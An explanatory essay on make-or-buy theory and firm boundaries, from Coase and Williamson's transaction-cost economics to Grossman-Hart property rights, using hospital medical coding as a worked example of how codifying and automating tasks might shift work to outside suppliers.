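# Why automating codifiable tasks can move work from firms to specialist suppliers, and what theories of make-or-buy say about it

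## The make-or-buy decision and what makes a task codifiable

A make-or-buy decision is a firm's choice between performing an activity itself and buying it from another firm. Together, these decisions set the firm boundary, which separates the activities a firm performs under its own ownership and direction from those it buys. Since the 1930s, economists have tried to explain what determines this boundary and how new technology moves it.

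A hospital, for example, can employ its own medical coders or outsource the work to a separate firm that codes for many hospitals. Coders turn a patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which the hospital uses to bill the insurer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Records Specialists*, an official profile of the American occupation that includes coders, describes people who check records for completeness and assign codes from a classification system, but who also meet with nurses and other clinicians to clarify diagnoses. The occupation had about 194,800 jobs in 2024. Hospitals accounted for 28% of them, physicians' offices for 19%, and "administrative and support services", an industry class that includes firms doing office work for other firms, for 8%. These shares suggest that both arrangements are in use, but they are a poor measure of outsourcing because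 the profile does not record who the work was for.

### Why firms exist at all

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why, if prices can coordinate production, "is there any organisation?" Economists of the time described prices as directing resources to their best use with nobody in charge. That description fails inside a firm, where a workman moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to, not because relative prices have changed.

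His answer was that using the market is costly. A buyer has to find out what the relevant prices are, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long contract avoids some of this repeated bargaining, but the buyer cannot foresee exactly what he will want, so the contract can describe the service only in general terms and leave the details for later. Employment is a contract of this kind. For a wage, the worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits, and one contract replaces a series of them. If a backlog builds up in a hospital's cardiology department, a supervisor can move a coder the hospital employs to the cardiology records without renegotiating her contract.

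Economists now use the term transaction costs for these expenses of finding a supplier, agreeing terms, checking performance and settling disputes. Firms save on them by doing work internally, but Coase argued that organising work has its own costs, which rise as a firm grows. Each further transaction becomes harder to manage, and the entrepreneur makes more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. These rising costs explain why one giant firm doesn't carry on all production. A firm tends to expand until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as buying it on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it. The comparison applies to each activity separately, so a hospital may have good reason to run its own operating theatres but buy its coding.

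### The comparison as an inequality

For a single activity, the rule is to buy when

**p + G < c + K**

Here p is the supplier's price and G is the interface cost, which is the buyer's cost of specifying, monitoring and administering the supplier's work. The internal production cost is c, and the internal governance cost is K. For the hospital, p is the coding firm's fee, and G covers drafting the contract, giving the firm secure access to records, auditing a sample of its codes and arguing about the errors. Wages and software for the hospital's own coders make up c, while K is the cost of recruiting them, supervising them and tracking whether they comply with the rules.

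Altindag, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Routine Work, Firm Boundaries, and the Rise of Local Supplier Entry*, use a closely related formula and list medical coding among the activities it fits. They define the buyer's gain from outsourcing as the internal cost minus the supplier's price and the interface cost. They represent internal cost with a single term for governance. Separating production cost from governance cost helps because a machine can make coding cheaper without making coders easier to manage.

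They also point out that outsourcing shifts much of the work of managing people and handling exceptions to the supplier, leaving the buyer with fewer outcomes to check. The supplier has to recover the expense of that work in its price, so p already includes the supplier's governance costs. Buying therefore saves money only if the supplier's governance or production costs are lower by enough to cover G.

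Some factors in the comparison are hard to value in money. If a hospital rebuilds its systems around one coding firm, that investment is worth less with any other supplier, so the firm may demand better terms, a problem known as hold-up. Ownership of the software and records also affects who has reason to improve them. Taxes matter too. Coase observed that a sales tax applies to a purchase between firms but not to the same transaction inside one, and so tends to make firms larger. Still, for much office work, G is probably the term that varies most from task to task, and it depends on how well the buyer can specify what it wants and check whether it got it.

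### Codifiable, tacit and routine tasks

A task is codifiable if either its steps or its results can be written down so that someone outside the firm can perform or check it. A buyer who can check the result may not need to know the steps.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, draws the usual distinction between codifiable and tacit knowledge. Codifiable knowledge is explicit rules and procedures that can be recorded in manuals, books and databases. Tacit knowledge is skills and insights that people find difficult to articulate and mostly learn by working alongside someone who has them. In Ide's model, outsiders can see how productive an expert is but not how the expert achieves that productivity. A contract to pass on the expertise is incomplete because no third party could verify that the expert had fulfilled it.

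The two kinds of knowledge depend on each other, since written instructions usually take some tacit knowledge to apply. Hospital coding, for example, has more detailed rules than most office tasks, and according to the American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), established guidelines and official conventions have always governed it. But the fact sheet also calls human validation essential, and most of it concerns a dispute with insurers over whether hospitals' codes are right. The association alleges that some insurers use automated edits to cut payments without reading the medical documentation, while some insurers assert that hospitals' AI tools are inflating the codes. The association represents the hospitals, so its account of who is at fault deserves some caution. Whoever is at fault, the dispute matters for the make-or-buy decision because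 it shows that experts using the same rules can disagree about whether a code fits a patient. A hospital and its coding supplier could disagree in the same way.

Codifiability is thus a matter of degree, and the vocabulary is disputed. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offers a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge and tries to make economists' use of these terms more precise. A task that nobody has written down may still be one that somebody could write down if the saving justified the effort.

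In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in this sense, but driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque were not at the time, although most adults do both easily. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had already given the reason: "We can know more than we can tell". A bank clerk could read the cheque but could not state the rules for reading it. Whether a task is routine depends on whether someone can spell out the procedure, and has little to do with whether people find it dull or easy. Routine-cognitive work is rule-based mental work, such as bookkeeping or claims processing. It includes most of medical coding, but not the conversations on the ward.

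### How economists measure routineness

No data set records which jobs have procedures that someone could spell out, so economists build scores from descriptions of occupations. Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Examiners from the US Department of Labor had rated more than 12,000 occupations for it on 44 dimensions. Autor and colleagues measured routine-cognitive work by the rating for adaptability to work requiring "set limits, tolerances, or standards", and routine-manual work by the rating for finger dexterity. Because the ratings have no natural scale, they converted the ratings into percentiles of the 1960 distribution.

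Two industries that were 10 percentage points apart in routine task share in 1960 were, by their estimate, about 19 points apart in the ranking of computer adoption by 1997, although the routine share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries. This result supports using the score to predict computerisation, but it doesn't show whether the score also predicts outsourcing.

Most later work relies on O*NET, the occupational database that replaced the dictionary in 1998. A table in *occ2vec* (2021) gives a common recipe for the routine-cognitive score, which combines the importance of repeating the same tasks, the importance of being exact or accurate, and how structured the work is. Altindag and colleagues instead average the importance of repetition with the degree to which the job is already automated. They classify occupations scoring above the 66th percentile as routine,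 and use the share of local employment in those occupations as a proxy for codifiable work. They acknowledge that they do not observe contractibility (whether a task can be specified in advance and verified afterwards by a third party). Automation is a slightly awkward measure of this, because a heavily automated job can still be hard to specify to an outsider, while one done entirely by hand can be easy to specify.

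A larger weakness is that the scores are occupation averages, so a coder in a small clinic and one who handles transplant cases get the same number. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) notes that such averages cannot show variation within an occupation, and builds an alternative from 750 million Chinese job advertisements. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) addresses the same problem by supplementing the occupation scores with measures drawn from the wording of each advertisement.

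Jobs also change while their titles stay the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) matched occupations between the 2018 and 2022 editions of the American database and found that 46% had gained or lost tasks. Some of these changes may only reflect analysts revising their descriptions. In *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, Consoli, Marin and colleagues attribute a third of the decline in routine-task use between 1980 and 2010 to shifts within occupations. A study that fixes each occupation's score at one date would miss these shifts.

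The O*NET update list for medical coders shows a task list that an analyst last revised in 2020 and no work-context ratings, which include repetition, exactness and structure. A researcher who wants a routine score for coders therefore has to borrow one from an older or neighbouring occupation. The buyer needs to know whether it can check an outsider's output, and even a perfect score would not measure that, because repetition and exactness describe what the work is like for the worker.

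### Machines, standards and suppliers

Accounts of technology and outsourcing often treat three events as one: a machine performs the task, the firm standardises the task, and the work moves to another firm. Each can happen without the others. A hospital can install software that proposes codes and keep its own staff to confirm them. It can write a detailed coding manual and an audit plan while the same people keep coding by hand. Or it can send its records to an outside firm whose coders also work by hand, following the guidelines the hospital's own staff had used.

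The computers that Autor and colleagues studied could perform a task only if a programmer wrote the rules, so mechanising a task required codifying it. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026), in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, argue that AI removes this requirement. A system that learns from data can perform a task whose rules nobody has stated, and even its makers cannot fully state them afterwards. They call this "tacit machine knowledge". People pass on their tacit knowledge slowly, from one person to another, whereas a trained model can be copied and sold.

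Their example is NotCo, a food company whose AI system, Giuseppe, proposes plant-based recipes. Giuseppe helped the company choose pineapple and cabbage as ingredients for a milk substitute. In 2022 NotCo raised $70 million for a business that lets other consumer-goods companies use the system, so these companies can buy an ability that nobody has codified. In 2025 NotCo announced a partnership with the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut.

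Buyers still have to judge what they get. An early Giuseppe recipe contained dill, and the milk came out green. Anyone in the kitchen could see the problem, but it didn't show up in the data. One company's history cannot show how common such sales will become, but it suggests that a written standard for the result may still matter for outsourcing even when automation no longer requires written steps. Without a standard to check against, a buyer needs its own people who can judge the product.

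Outsourcing is also different from offshoring, which means moving an activity to another country, inside or outside the firm. A hospital group's coding could be done by its own staff or by a supplier, at home or abroad.

| | Home country | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the firm** | The group's own coding department | A coding office the group owns overseas |
| **At another firm** | A domestic coding company | A foreign coding company |

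Clear specifications make work easier both to hand to an outsider and to run from a distance, which is probably why people confuse the two. But Altindag and colleagues point out that many activities a firm can hand to an outsider, such as facilities support and on-site administration, still need someone nearby. A hospital's electronic records can go wherever privacy law and the hospital allow, but a contractor who cleans the wards has to work on site.

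### What technology can change

New technology can act on any of the four terms in the inequality:

- The supplier's price, p, falls if the coding firm automates and competition makes it pass on the saving.
- The interface cost, G, falls if electronic records and common formats make it cheaper to specify the work and audit the codes.
- The internal production cost, c, falls if the hospital can license coding software for its own staff.
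- The internal governance cost, K, falls if the hospital can track its coders' speed and accuracy without a supervisor reading over their work.

A lower p or G favours buying, and a lower c or K favours keeping the work in-house. A single technology usually changes several of these terms together, which makes its effect hard to predict. Suppose coding software saves hospitals and coding firms the same amount per record. If the coding firms pass on the whole saving, the comparison does not change, even though far fewer people may now be coding. If they keep part of it as profit, the comparison shifts in favour of in-house work. The effect of an auditing tool is hard to predict for the same reason, since it can check a supplier's codes or an employee's. Work moves out only where p + G falls by more than c + K, and then only for activities where the two totals were already close.

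Altindag and colleagues build a version of this condition into their model by assuming that structure in a task lowers the external interface cost by more than it lowers the cost of governing the work internally. Structure above some cutoff favours outsourcing only if this assumption holds.

Coase recognised in 1937 that a new technology can make firms either larger or smaller. His main text says that the telephone and the telegraph will tend to make firms larger, because they reduce the cost of organising people who are far apart. But he adds in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market. If the telephone reduces the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising, firms will shrink.

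## The risk of hold-up and the cost of adapting a contract

Coase explained why firms exist, but he gave little guidance on which activities belong inside them. Anyone can attribute an arrangement to transaction costs after the fact, and the concept explains nothing if it is used this way. Williamson (2009) accepted in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that the concept had acquired a bad name for this reason. He responded by specifying in advance which kinds of transaction are costly to run through a market, so that the theory could be tested against data and found wrong.

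### How an incomplete contract leads to bargaining

Williamson's account starts from bounded rationality, an idea he took from the social scientist Herbert Simon. People try to act rationally, but they can foresee and calculate only so much, so complex contracts have gaps, as Coase had seen. These gaps alone do little harm, because most people keep their word most of the time and can settle small omissions as they come up.

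Gaps in a contract become dangerous when one side has made an investment that loses value outside the relationship, a property economists call asset specificity. A buyer may have a dozen bidders at the outset. Once the winner has installed special equipment or trained its staff in the buyer's methods, replacing the other becomes expensive for both sides, so the buyer is now negotiating with a single supplier. If something happens that the contract does not cover, such as a surge in demand or a change of design, one side has to propose new terms, and both know that the other cannot easily leave.

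Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give a numerical example of such a case. The owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs the owner $1,500 a day, and buying and installing it costs the equivalent of $4,000 a day over its life, so he breaks even. If he removed the press, it would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day elsewhere. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it where it stands.

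| | Dollars a day |
|---|---|
| Value that depends on keeping the press in place (5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000) | 3,000 |
| Part of it that the first publisher can seize (5,500 − 3,500) | 2,000 |

Once the press is installed, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer $3,600. The owner loses $1,900 a day on his investment if he accepts, but he would lose more by turning to the second publisher. If there were no second publisher, he would have reason to accept anything above $2,500, and the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

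The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that misses a day's printing loses that day's sales, so he can claim a breakdown and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues add that this threat remains even when the contract specifies every aspect of quality and a court would enforce it, which is important for codifiable work. Waiting for the court may cost the publisher more than giving in.

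The $2,000 is only a transfer between the publisher and the press owner, so the waste comes from what they do to protect themselves. The publisher may pay for a standby press, and the owner may buy a general-purpose machine where a specialised one would do the job better. Klein and colleagues thought the risk of hold-up explained who owned printing presses in their day. Newspaper publishers generally owned theirs, because the news could not wait for a distant printer. Book publishers, who plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally did not. Magazine publishers mostly used outside printers, probably under long contracts.

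The prospect of future business also protects firms. If the buyer pays slightly more than the supplier needs, the supplier has something to lose by cheating. If this premium is *m* a year indefinitely and the interest rate is *r*, the supplier does better by staying honest as long as *m/r* exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. At 5% interest, a supplier who could seize $100,000 would need a premium of more than $5,000 a year. The more there is to seize, the larger the premium has to be and the more the two sides will spend on lawyers. Klein and colleagues assume that the cost of owning and managing the asset does not rise in the same way. On that assumption, specificity raises the cost of buying in the inequality p + G < c + K but barely changes the cost of in-house work.

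### What internal authority costs

Inside a firm, a common boss can settle the same dispute, and courts mostly stay out of quarrels between divisions. But a salaried division manager does not keep what the division saves, so he or she has less reason to save it.

Williamson thought that a firm could not combine the incentives of a separate supplier with the coordination of a single owner by buying the supplier, letting it run as before with its own profits, and stepping in only when coordination would help. If this worked, the merged firm would never do worse than the two separate firms, and repeated mergers could leave one firm running the whole economy. He thought it fails because nobody can enforce the promises behind it. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profit away from the division through depreciation charges and internal prices. The division's managers no longer own the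 equipment, and if they neglect it, the damage shows up late. Office politics also increase as the firm gets larger.

The lecture lists complexity, asset specificity and disturbances as the attributes that decide where a transaction belongs. The list in most textbooks comes from an article Williamson published in 1979, and consists of asset specificity, uncertainty and frequency. Frequency matters because an in-house department has set-up costs that only repeated use can repay. For a moderate amount of uncertainty, the predictions are:

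| | Standard investment | Partly specific investment | Highly specific investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occasional purchase** | Ordinary market purchase | Contract with an outside arbitrator | Contract with an outside arbitrator |
| **Recurrent purchase** | Ordinary market purchase | Long-term relationship between independent firms | In-house production |

More uncertainty makes little difference to a standard purchase, since either side can trade with someone else. A hospital that needs ordinary records coded every day, by coders with skills that any hospital can use, can treat coding as a standard purchase. Uncertainty most strains long-term relationships between independent firms. These firms have to renegotiate more often, and may redesign the product to a common standard or merge.

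### The dispute over Fisher Body

The most famous example in this literature is a 1919 contract between General Motors and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. Car makers were changing from open, largely wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required specialised stamping machines. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors encouraged Fisher to invest by agreeing to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. This protected Fisher but exposed General Motors to a monopoly price. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6%, barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than it charged other car makers for similar bodies, and sent price disputes to arbitration.

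Demand for closed bodies then grew faster than anyone had expected. By 1924 more than 65% of the cars General Motors produced had them. The contract's definition of cost excluded interest on capital, so the 17.6% markup had to cover it. As Fisher produced more bodies per dollar of equipment, the same markup became much more generous. In this account, Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

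Coase rejected this account. In a 2000 article, he argued that no hold-up had occurred, that General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and that Fisher had built body plants near General Motors' assembly plants before the merger. He had long cited A. O. Smith, an independent company that used highly specialised equipment to make car frames for General Motors. In his view, long contracts and the wish for repeat orders were usually enough to stop such a supplier from taking advantage of its customer.

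Klein and colleagues had mentioned the 60% stake in a footnote, where they judged that the Fisher brothers kept complete control despite it. So the disagreement is partly over who ran the company and partly over where it put its factories. It was awkward because Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, described the hold-up argument as an extension of Coase's own 1937 article. The printing-press arithmetic may be right even if Coase is right about Fisher. But a merger that the leading economists in the field interpret in opposite ways is weak evidence that hold-up is common.

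### Contracts that are expensive to change

A contract can be costly even when nobody behaves badly. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models a buyer who has to decide how much to spend on a design before the work begins. The model is based on facts from private construction, where a less complete design means more changes once the builder is on site.

Under a fixed-price contract the builder keeps every dollar it saves, so it has a strong incentive to keep costs down. But each change to the plan means the buyer has to renegotiate the price with the one builder already on the job. Under a cost-plus contract the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee. Changes then cause little argument, because the builder recovers the cost of whatever the buyer asks for, but the builder also has little reason to economise.

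Suppose a fixed price would lead the builder to save $60,000, but each change would then cost $10,000 in delay and haggling on top of the work itself. The fixed price is better than cost-plus only if the job needs fewer than six changes. The buyer could pay architects to foresee more of the changes, which costs much less for a warehouse than for an operating theatre. The model therefore predicts fixed prices and full designs for simple projects, and cost-plus contracts with sketchier designs for complex ones.

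*Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, a working-paper version, applies the same reasoning to the make-or-buy decision and finds that complexity favours in-house production. The intuition is that a salaried employee is like a cost-plus contractor, who has little reason to save money but does not demand a new price whenever the instructions change.

American procurement policy follows a similar logic. A fixed-price contract may be unsuitable if the government cannot predict the price and risk adequately or if the programme is technically complex, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* (Warren, 2014) provides better evidence of cause and effect. When contracting officers retire, their colleagues have more contracts to write and less time for each. The study covers 150,000 contracts from 85 procurement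 offices over 11 years. Heavier workloads led to fewer firm-fixed-price contracts and less competitive bidding, with more risk of renegotiation and higher costs. The timing of retirements probably has little to do with how complex the purchases are, so the result suggests that the effort of writing a contract affects its form.

Buyers also pay in advance for expected changes. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2004), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, found that renegotiation costs were an important influence on contractors' bids for highway repairs. A vague specification thus raises the supplier's price, p, as well as the interface cost, G. Competitive bidding can make things worse, because it may stop the builder from telling the buyer about flaws in the design. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis raised this possibility in *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement*, after examining private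 building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000.

### The classic tests

*Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (1982) tests the theory on car components. Monteverde and Teece reasoned that a supplier that helps to develop a part learns things its rivals do not know, partly at the car maker's expense, and can exploit this lead later. Their main measure was the engineering effort that went into designing a part. Across 133 components, General Motors and Ford were more likely to make a part themselves if it took more engineering effort or was specific to one car maker.

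The blog post *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022) reprints the article's conclusion, which attributes the result to the fact that know-how does not pass from one supplier to the next "like a book of blueprints". According to the same passage, Japanese car makers owned less of their supply chain but apparently avoided the problem because they and their suppliers cooperated closely. Ownership may therefore have been Detroit's answer to specific know-how, but not the only workable one.

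Masten (1984) classified the parts for an aerospace system by whether they were specialised to the buyer and whether they were complex. Parts that were both had a 92% probability of being made in-house, compared with 31% for specialised but simple parts and below 2% for unspecialised parts. This closely fits the theory, which predicts that a gap in the contract should do most damage where the parties cannot leave each other. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, a survey of the evidence, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) were surprised by how few studies directly test the combination of specialisation and complexity.

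In the coal industry, buyers and suppliers can often protect relationship-specific investments by contract, without merging. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) examined 277 contracts between mines and electric utilities and found that the parties agreed to longer contracts when such investments mattered more. Schmitt and Van Biesebroeck (2017), in *Governing supply relationships*, summarise his broader 1985 study of how utilities arrange their coal supply. Most utilities relied on contract terms and pricing formulas, and common ownership appeared only in extreme cases, where a power station stood at the mouth of the mine that fed it.

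Overall, the tests favour the theory. Lafontaine and Slade found almost no statistically significant result against it in studies of manufacturers and their suppliers. The evidence on uncertainty is thinner than the evidence on specificity. In the four studies of uncertainty that Lafontaine and Slade list, every significant effect was towards integration, but some effects were insignificant. Wolter and Veloso, in *The Effects of Innovation on Vertical Structure*, consider the evidence on innovation ambiguous and argue that different kinds of innovation push firms in different directions, so treating new technology as just another source of uncertainty may be misleading.

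### What the measures capture

Data sets do not measure asset specificity directly, so researchers use proxies. Lafontaine and Slade's tables list the engineering effort that Monteverde and Teece measured under both human-capital specificity and complexity. A part that takes a lot of engineering may give its supplier know-how that the buyer cannot get elsewhere, which creates a risk of hold-up. Its design may also keep changing, in which case Bajari and Tadelis's explanation, the cost of adapting the contract, is enough without hold-up. Or perhaps General Motors had better engineers than its suppliers did. All three explanations would produce the same coefficient. The property-rights theory, in which ownership depends on whose investment matters most, can even predict that greater specificity will favour an independent supplier.

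Much of the data also comes from interviews and questionnaires, and managers may think of a part as special because their firm makes it. Causation may also run in reverse, since a company that has decided to make a part itself can safely give it an unusual design. Klein and colleagues and Williamson both recognised that firms choose how specific their investments are. Lafontaine and Slade acknowledge many of these problems, but rely on the agreement among numerous studies of different industries. That is reasonable if the errors differ from study to study, but agreement is much weaker evidence if most of the studies share the same flaw.

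Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, avoided part of the difficulty by using a change that the firms had not chosen. The Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990 reduced the specificity of some American utilities' coal purchases. Kacker compared the utilities before and after the change and found broad support for the theory. But the outcome studied was contract design, so the study doesn't show that lower specificity moves work across the firm boundary.

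Schmitt and Van Biesebroeck used data on about 55,000 purchases of car components to try to separate the explanations. Simpler components were more likely to go through arm's-length supply. When performance requirements were hard to codify, suppliers tended to make only a few components and to collaborate closely with a few buyers. Schmitt and Van Biesebroeck conclude that car makers produce a complex component in-house only if its requirements are hard to codify and suppliers' capabilities are also low. But every purchase in their data came from an outside supplier, so this conclusion rests more on their framework than on their observations. They also use codifiability as their measure for the transaction-cost theory, whereas earlier studies used specificity, which is a different property.

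### Where codification enters

If complex work stays in-house because plans keep changing, a written standard can address the cause. Clear rules for unusual cases mean fewer surprises and fewer changes to negotiate, and they make a fixed price practical for more work. Trade economists use much the same argument to explain why firms buy routine tasks from independent suppliers abroad.

If firms keep work in-house because of the risk of hold-up, codification helps move it to suppliers only to the extent that it makes people and knowledge easier to replace. Medical coding is a favourable case because a coder who has learned the official classification can use it at any hospital, and a coding company that loses one client can move its staff to another. A hospital that writes down its local conventions can give the manual to its next supplier, which brings the hospital's know-how closer to Monteverde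 and Teece's book of blueprints.

Software can restore some of the risk of hold-up. Suppose a coding company builds a link to one hospital's record system, which has its own document types, department names and billing checks. The link codifies the work further, but it is useless to any other client. When the contract comes up for renewal, the hospital can press for a lower fee if the coding company paid for the link, and the coding company can press for a higher fee if the hospital paid. The coding company can also still threaten delay, because the hospital cannot send out its bills until its records are coded.

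A common data format would let either side reuse most of the link. Williamson notes that a buyer can often choose a less specific design like this, at some sacrifice in performance, but that some specificity develops only as people learn by carrying out the contract. After five years, a coding company knows how each surgeon words an operation note, and little of that will be in the manual. Codification may therefore bring a hospital many more bidders for its first contract but hardly any more at renewal.

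## Who owns the assets and who has reason to invest

Suppose a hospital worries about hold-up and buys the company that codes its records. The company's former owner stays on to run the coding department. She is as self-interested as before and still knows more about the work than anyone else at the hospital. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, objected that the transaction-cost account had never explained why someone in her position would behave better as an employee. They also asked what would limit the size of firms if common ownership always reduced opportunism.

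Williamson answered that question by pointing to manipulated accounts, neglected equipment and office politics. Grossman and Hart looked instead at the work each side does before any dispute arises. In their property-rights theory, ownership affects what each side can expect from later bargaining, and therefore how much effort it puts in beforehand. When a buyer acquires its supplier, the buyer has more incentive to make that effort and the supplier has less, so the same change in ownership produces both the benefits and the drawbacks of integration.

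### What an owner controls

Grossman and Hart define a firm as the assets it owns, such as machines, inventories and client lists. A contract can give someone else specific rights over an asset, but the owner keeps all the other rights, which economists call residual control rights. Their example is a contract between a publisher and a printer for a set number of copies. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't cover a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to print one. A publisher that owns the press can order the run, while an independent printer can refuse until the publisher offers a good price.

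This definition has some odd consequences, because how workers are paid doesn't affect whether their work is inside the firm. In the eighteenth century, much of shoemaking moved from workers' homes to factories, where workers used the factory owner's machines. Grossman and Hart count the factory as more integrated even if workers earned piece rates in both places. By the same reasoning, a freelance coder who works entirely on a hospital's computers and software is as much inside the firm as a salaried one.

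The theory also assumes that ownership gives a company no new information, because a parent company could carry out the same audits on an independent supplier as on its subsidiary. This assumption removes most of the difference between the interface cost, G, and the internal governance cost, K, and leaves only the effect of ownership on incentives. It makes the theory clearer, but also makes it a poor guide to any technology whose main effect is to let managers see more of what their own staff are doing.

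### How later bargaining affects earlier effort

The model has two periods. In the first, the two managers agree who will own what, and then each invests in the relationship. The contract cannot cover these investments, either because they are too complex to describe or because no court could verify them. In the second, the circumstances become clear, so the managers can describe exactly what they need, and they renegotiate at no cost.

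Because renegotiation is costless, the two sides always reach the efficient decision, and the second print run goes ahead no matter who owns the press. The only waste in Grossman and Hart's model comes from wrong investments at the start, whereas in the hold-up stories about missed newspapers and standby presses, the two sides waste money on threats and protection.

The owner gets better terms in the second period because it can do more if the talks fail. What a party would have in that case is its fallback. If the two sides split the gains from agreement equally, each manager invests up to the point where

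**½ × (extra value to the manager if talks fail) + ½ × (extra value if they succeed) = extra cost**

The talks never fail in the model, yet half of each manager's incentive depends on what would happen if they did.

Ownership of a buyer's and a supplier's assets can be arranged in three main ways: the buyer owns everything, the supplier owns everything, or each keeps its own. A single owner invests heavily, perhaps too heavily, while the manager of the other firm invests too little. Under separate ownership, both invest moderately. Separate ownership is therefore best when both investments matter, and single ownership is best when one matters much more than the other.

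### A worked example

The simplest case has one asset. Suppose coding depends on a software tool and the database of past decisions behind it. The supplier's effort, *e*, goes into training coders and correcting the database. It adds 10*e* to the value of the relationship and costs *e*²/2. The buyer's effort, *g*, goes into persuading surgeons to write clearer notes. It adds 4*g* and costs *g*²/2. All values are in thousands of dollars. With ideal contracts, the supplier would choose *e* = 10 and the buyer *g* = 4, for a net value of 50 + 8 = 58.

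Suppose no contract can cover either side's effort. If the talks fail, the side that owns the tool can still get 60% of the value of its own effort by finding another partner, while the other side gets nothing.

If the supplier owns the tool, its fallback is 6*e* and the buyer's is zero. Agreement produces 10*e* + 4*g*, so the gain over the fallbacks is 4*e* + 4*g*, and each side gets half. The supplier gets 6*e* + 2*e* + 2*g*, or 8*e* + 2*g*. Each extra unit of effort earns it 8, so it chooses *e* = 8. The buyer gets 2*e* + 2*g*, so it chooses *g* = 2.

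If the buyer owns the tool, its fallback is 2.4*g*. The same steps give the buyer a return of 3.2 per unit of its effort, while the supplier's return falls to 5.

| | Supplier's effort | Its net value | Buyer's effort | Its net value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier owns the tool (buying)** | 8 | 48 | 2 | 6 | 54 |
| **Buyer owns the tool (in-house)** | 5 | 37.5 | 3.2 | 7.68 | 45.18 |

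Buying is better by 8.82, though neither arrangement reaches 58. Taking the work in-house adds 1.68 because the hospital does more about its surgeons' notes, but it loses 10.5 because the people who run the coding put in much less effort.

Under these assumptions, the side whose effort is worth more is always the better owner. Asset specificity affects both sides equally, since either owner would lose 40% of the value of its effort outside the relationship. A transaction-cost economist who knew only that the investments were specific would lean towards integration, but a property-rights economist would first ask whose investments they were.

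### When a contract can cover one side's effort

Grossman and Hart show that ownership makes no difference if a contract can specify the investments or the later production decisions. Codification usually makes only some of the work contractible, so its effect depends on whose work that is.

Suppose an auditing tool lets the hospital specify and verify everything the supplier does. The contract can then require *e* = 10 under either form of ownership, and the supplier no longer needs the asset as an incentive. The hospital still does, because nobody can verify how hard it has tried to improve its surgeons' notes, so the hospital is now the best owner. If a contract could cover the hospital's effort instead of the supplier's, the supplier would remain the best owner.

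| Effort that a contract can cover | Supplier owns (buying) | Buyer owns (in-house) |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither side's** | 54 | 45.18 |
| **The supplier's** | 56 | 57.68 |
| **The buyer's** | 56 | 45.5 |
| **Both sides'** | 58 | 58 |

Codifying the supplier's work brings it in-house here, because it removes the reason for letting the supplier own anything. This is almost the reverse of the usual argument that firms outsource a task once they can specify and check it. If instead the hospital's effort had been worth 10 a unit and the supplier's 4, the hospital would have started as the better owner, and codifying the hospital's effort would have moved the work to the supplier.

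Antràs and Helpman (2008), in *Contractual Frictions and Global Sourcing*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of international trade. Firms choose whether to own their suppliers and which country to buy from, and how much a contract can cover varies by input and country. The final producer provides headquarters services, such as design and management, and the supplier provides components. Better contracts for components favour integration, while better contracts for headquarters services favour outsourcing. A general improvement in a country's courts could therefore favour either integration or outsourcing.

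But the effect may be weak in practice. Suppose the supplier's effort is spread over many separate tasks, and a contract can cover a share *s* of them by value. Supplier ownership of the tool then adds 10.5 × (1 − *s*) in value through extra supplier effort, while buyer ownership would add 1.68. The buyer becomes the better owner only when *s* exceeds 84%. Codifying half of the supplier's work would reduce the advantage of buying from 8.82 to 3.57, but buying would still be better.

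Even with full codification, in-house work comes out ahead by only 1.68 on a total of almost 58. A coding company that could do the work slightly more cheaply than the hospital would more than make up the difference. The same auditing tool also reduces G, which favours buying. The property-rights effect is therefore a reason to doubt that codification always moves work out of firms, but it is probably not strong enough on its own to bring much routine office work back in-house.

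### Employees and indispensable partners

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended Grossman and Hart's two-manager model to any number of assets and people, including employees who own nothing. They also reduced ownership to the right to exclude others from using an asset. An employer can dismiss one worker and keep the asset and everyone else, whereas a customer unhappy with one worker at an outside firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Workers therefore have more reason to act in the interest of the person who controls the assets they need.

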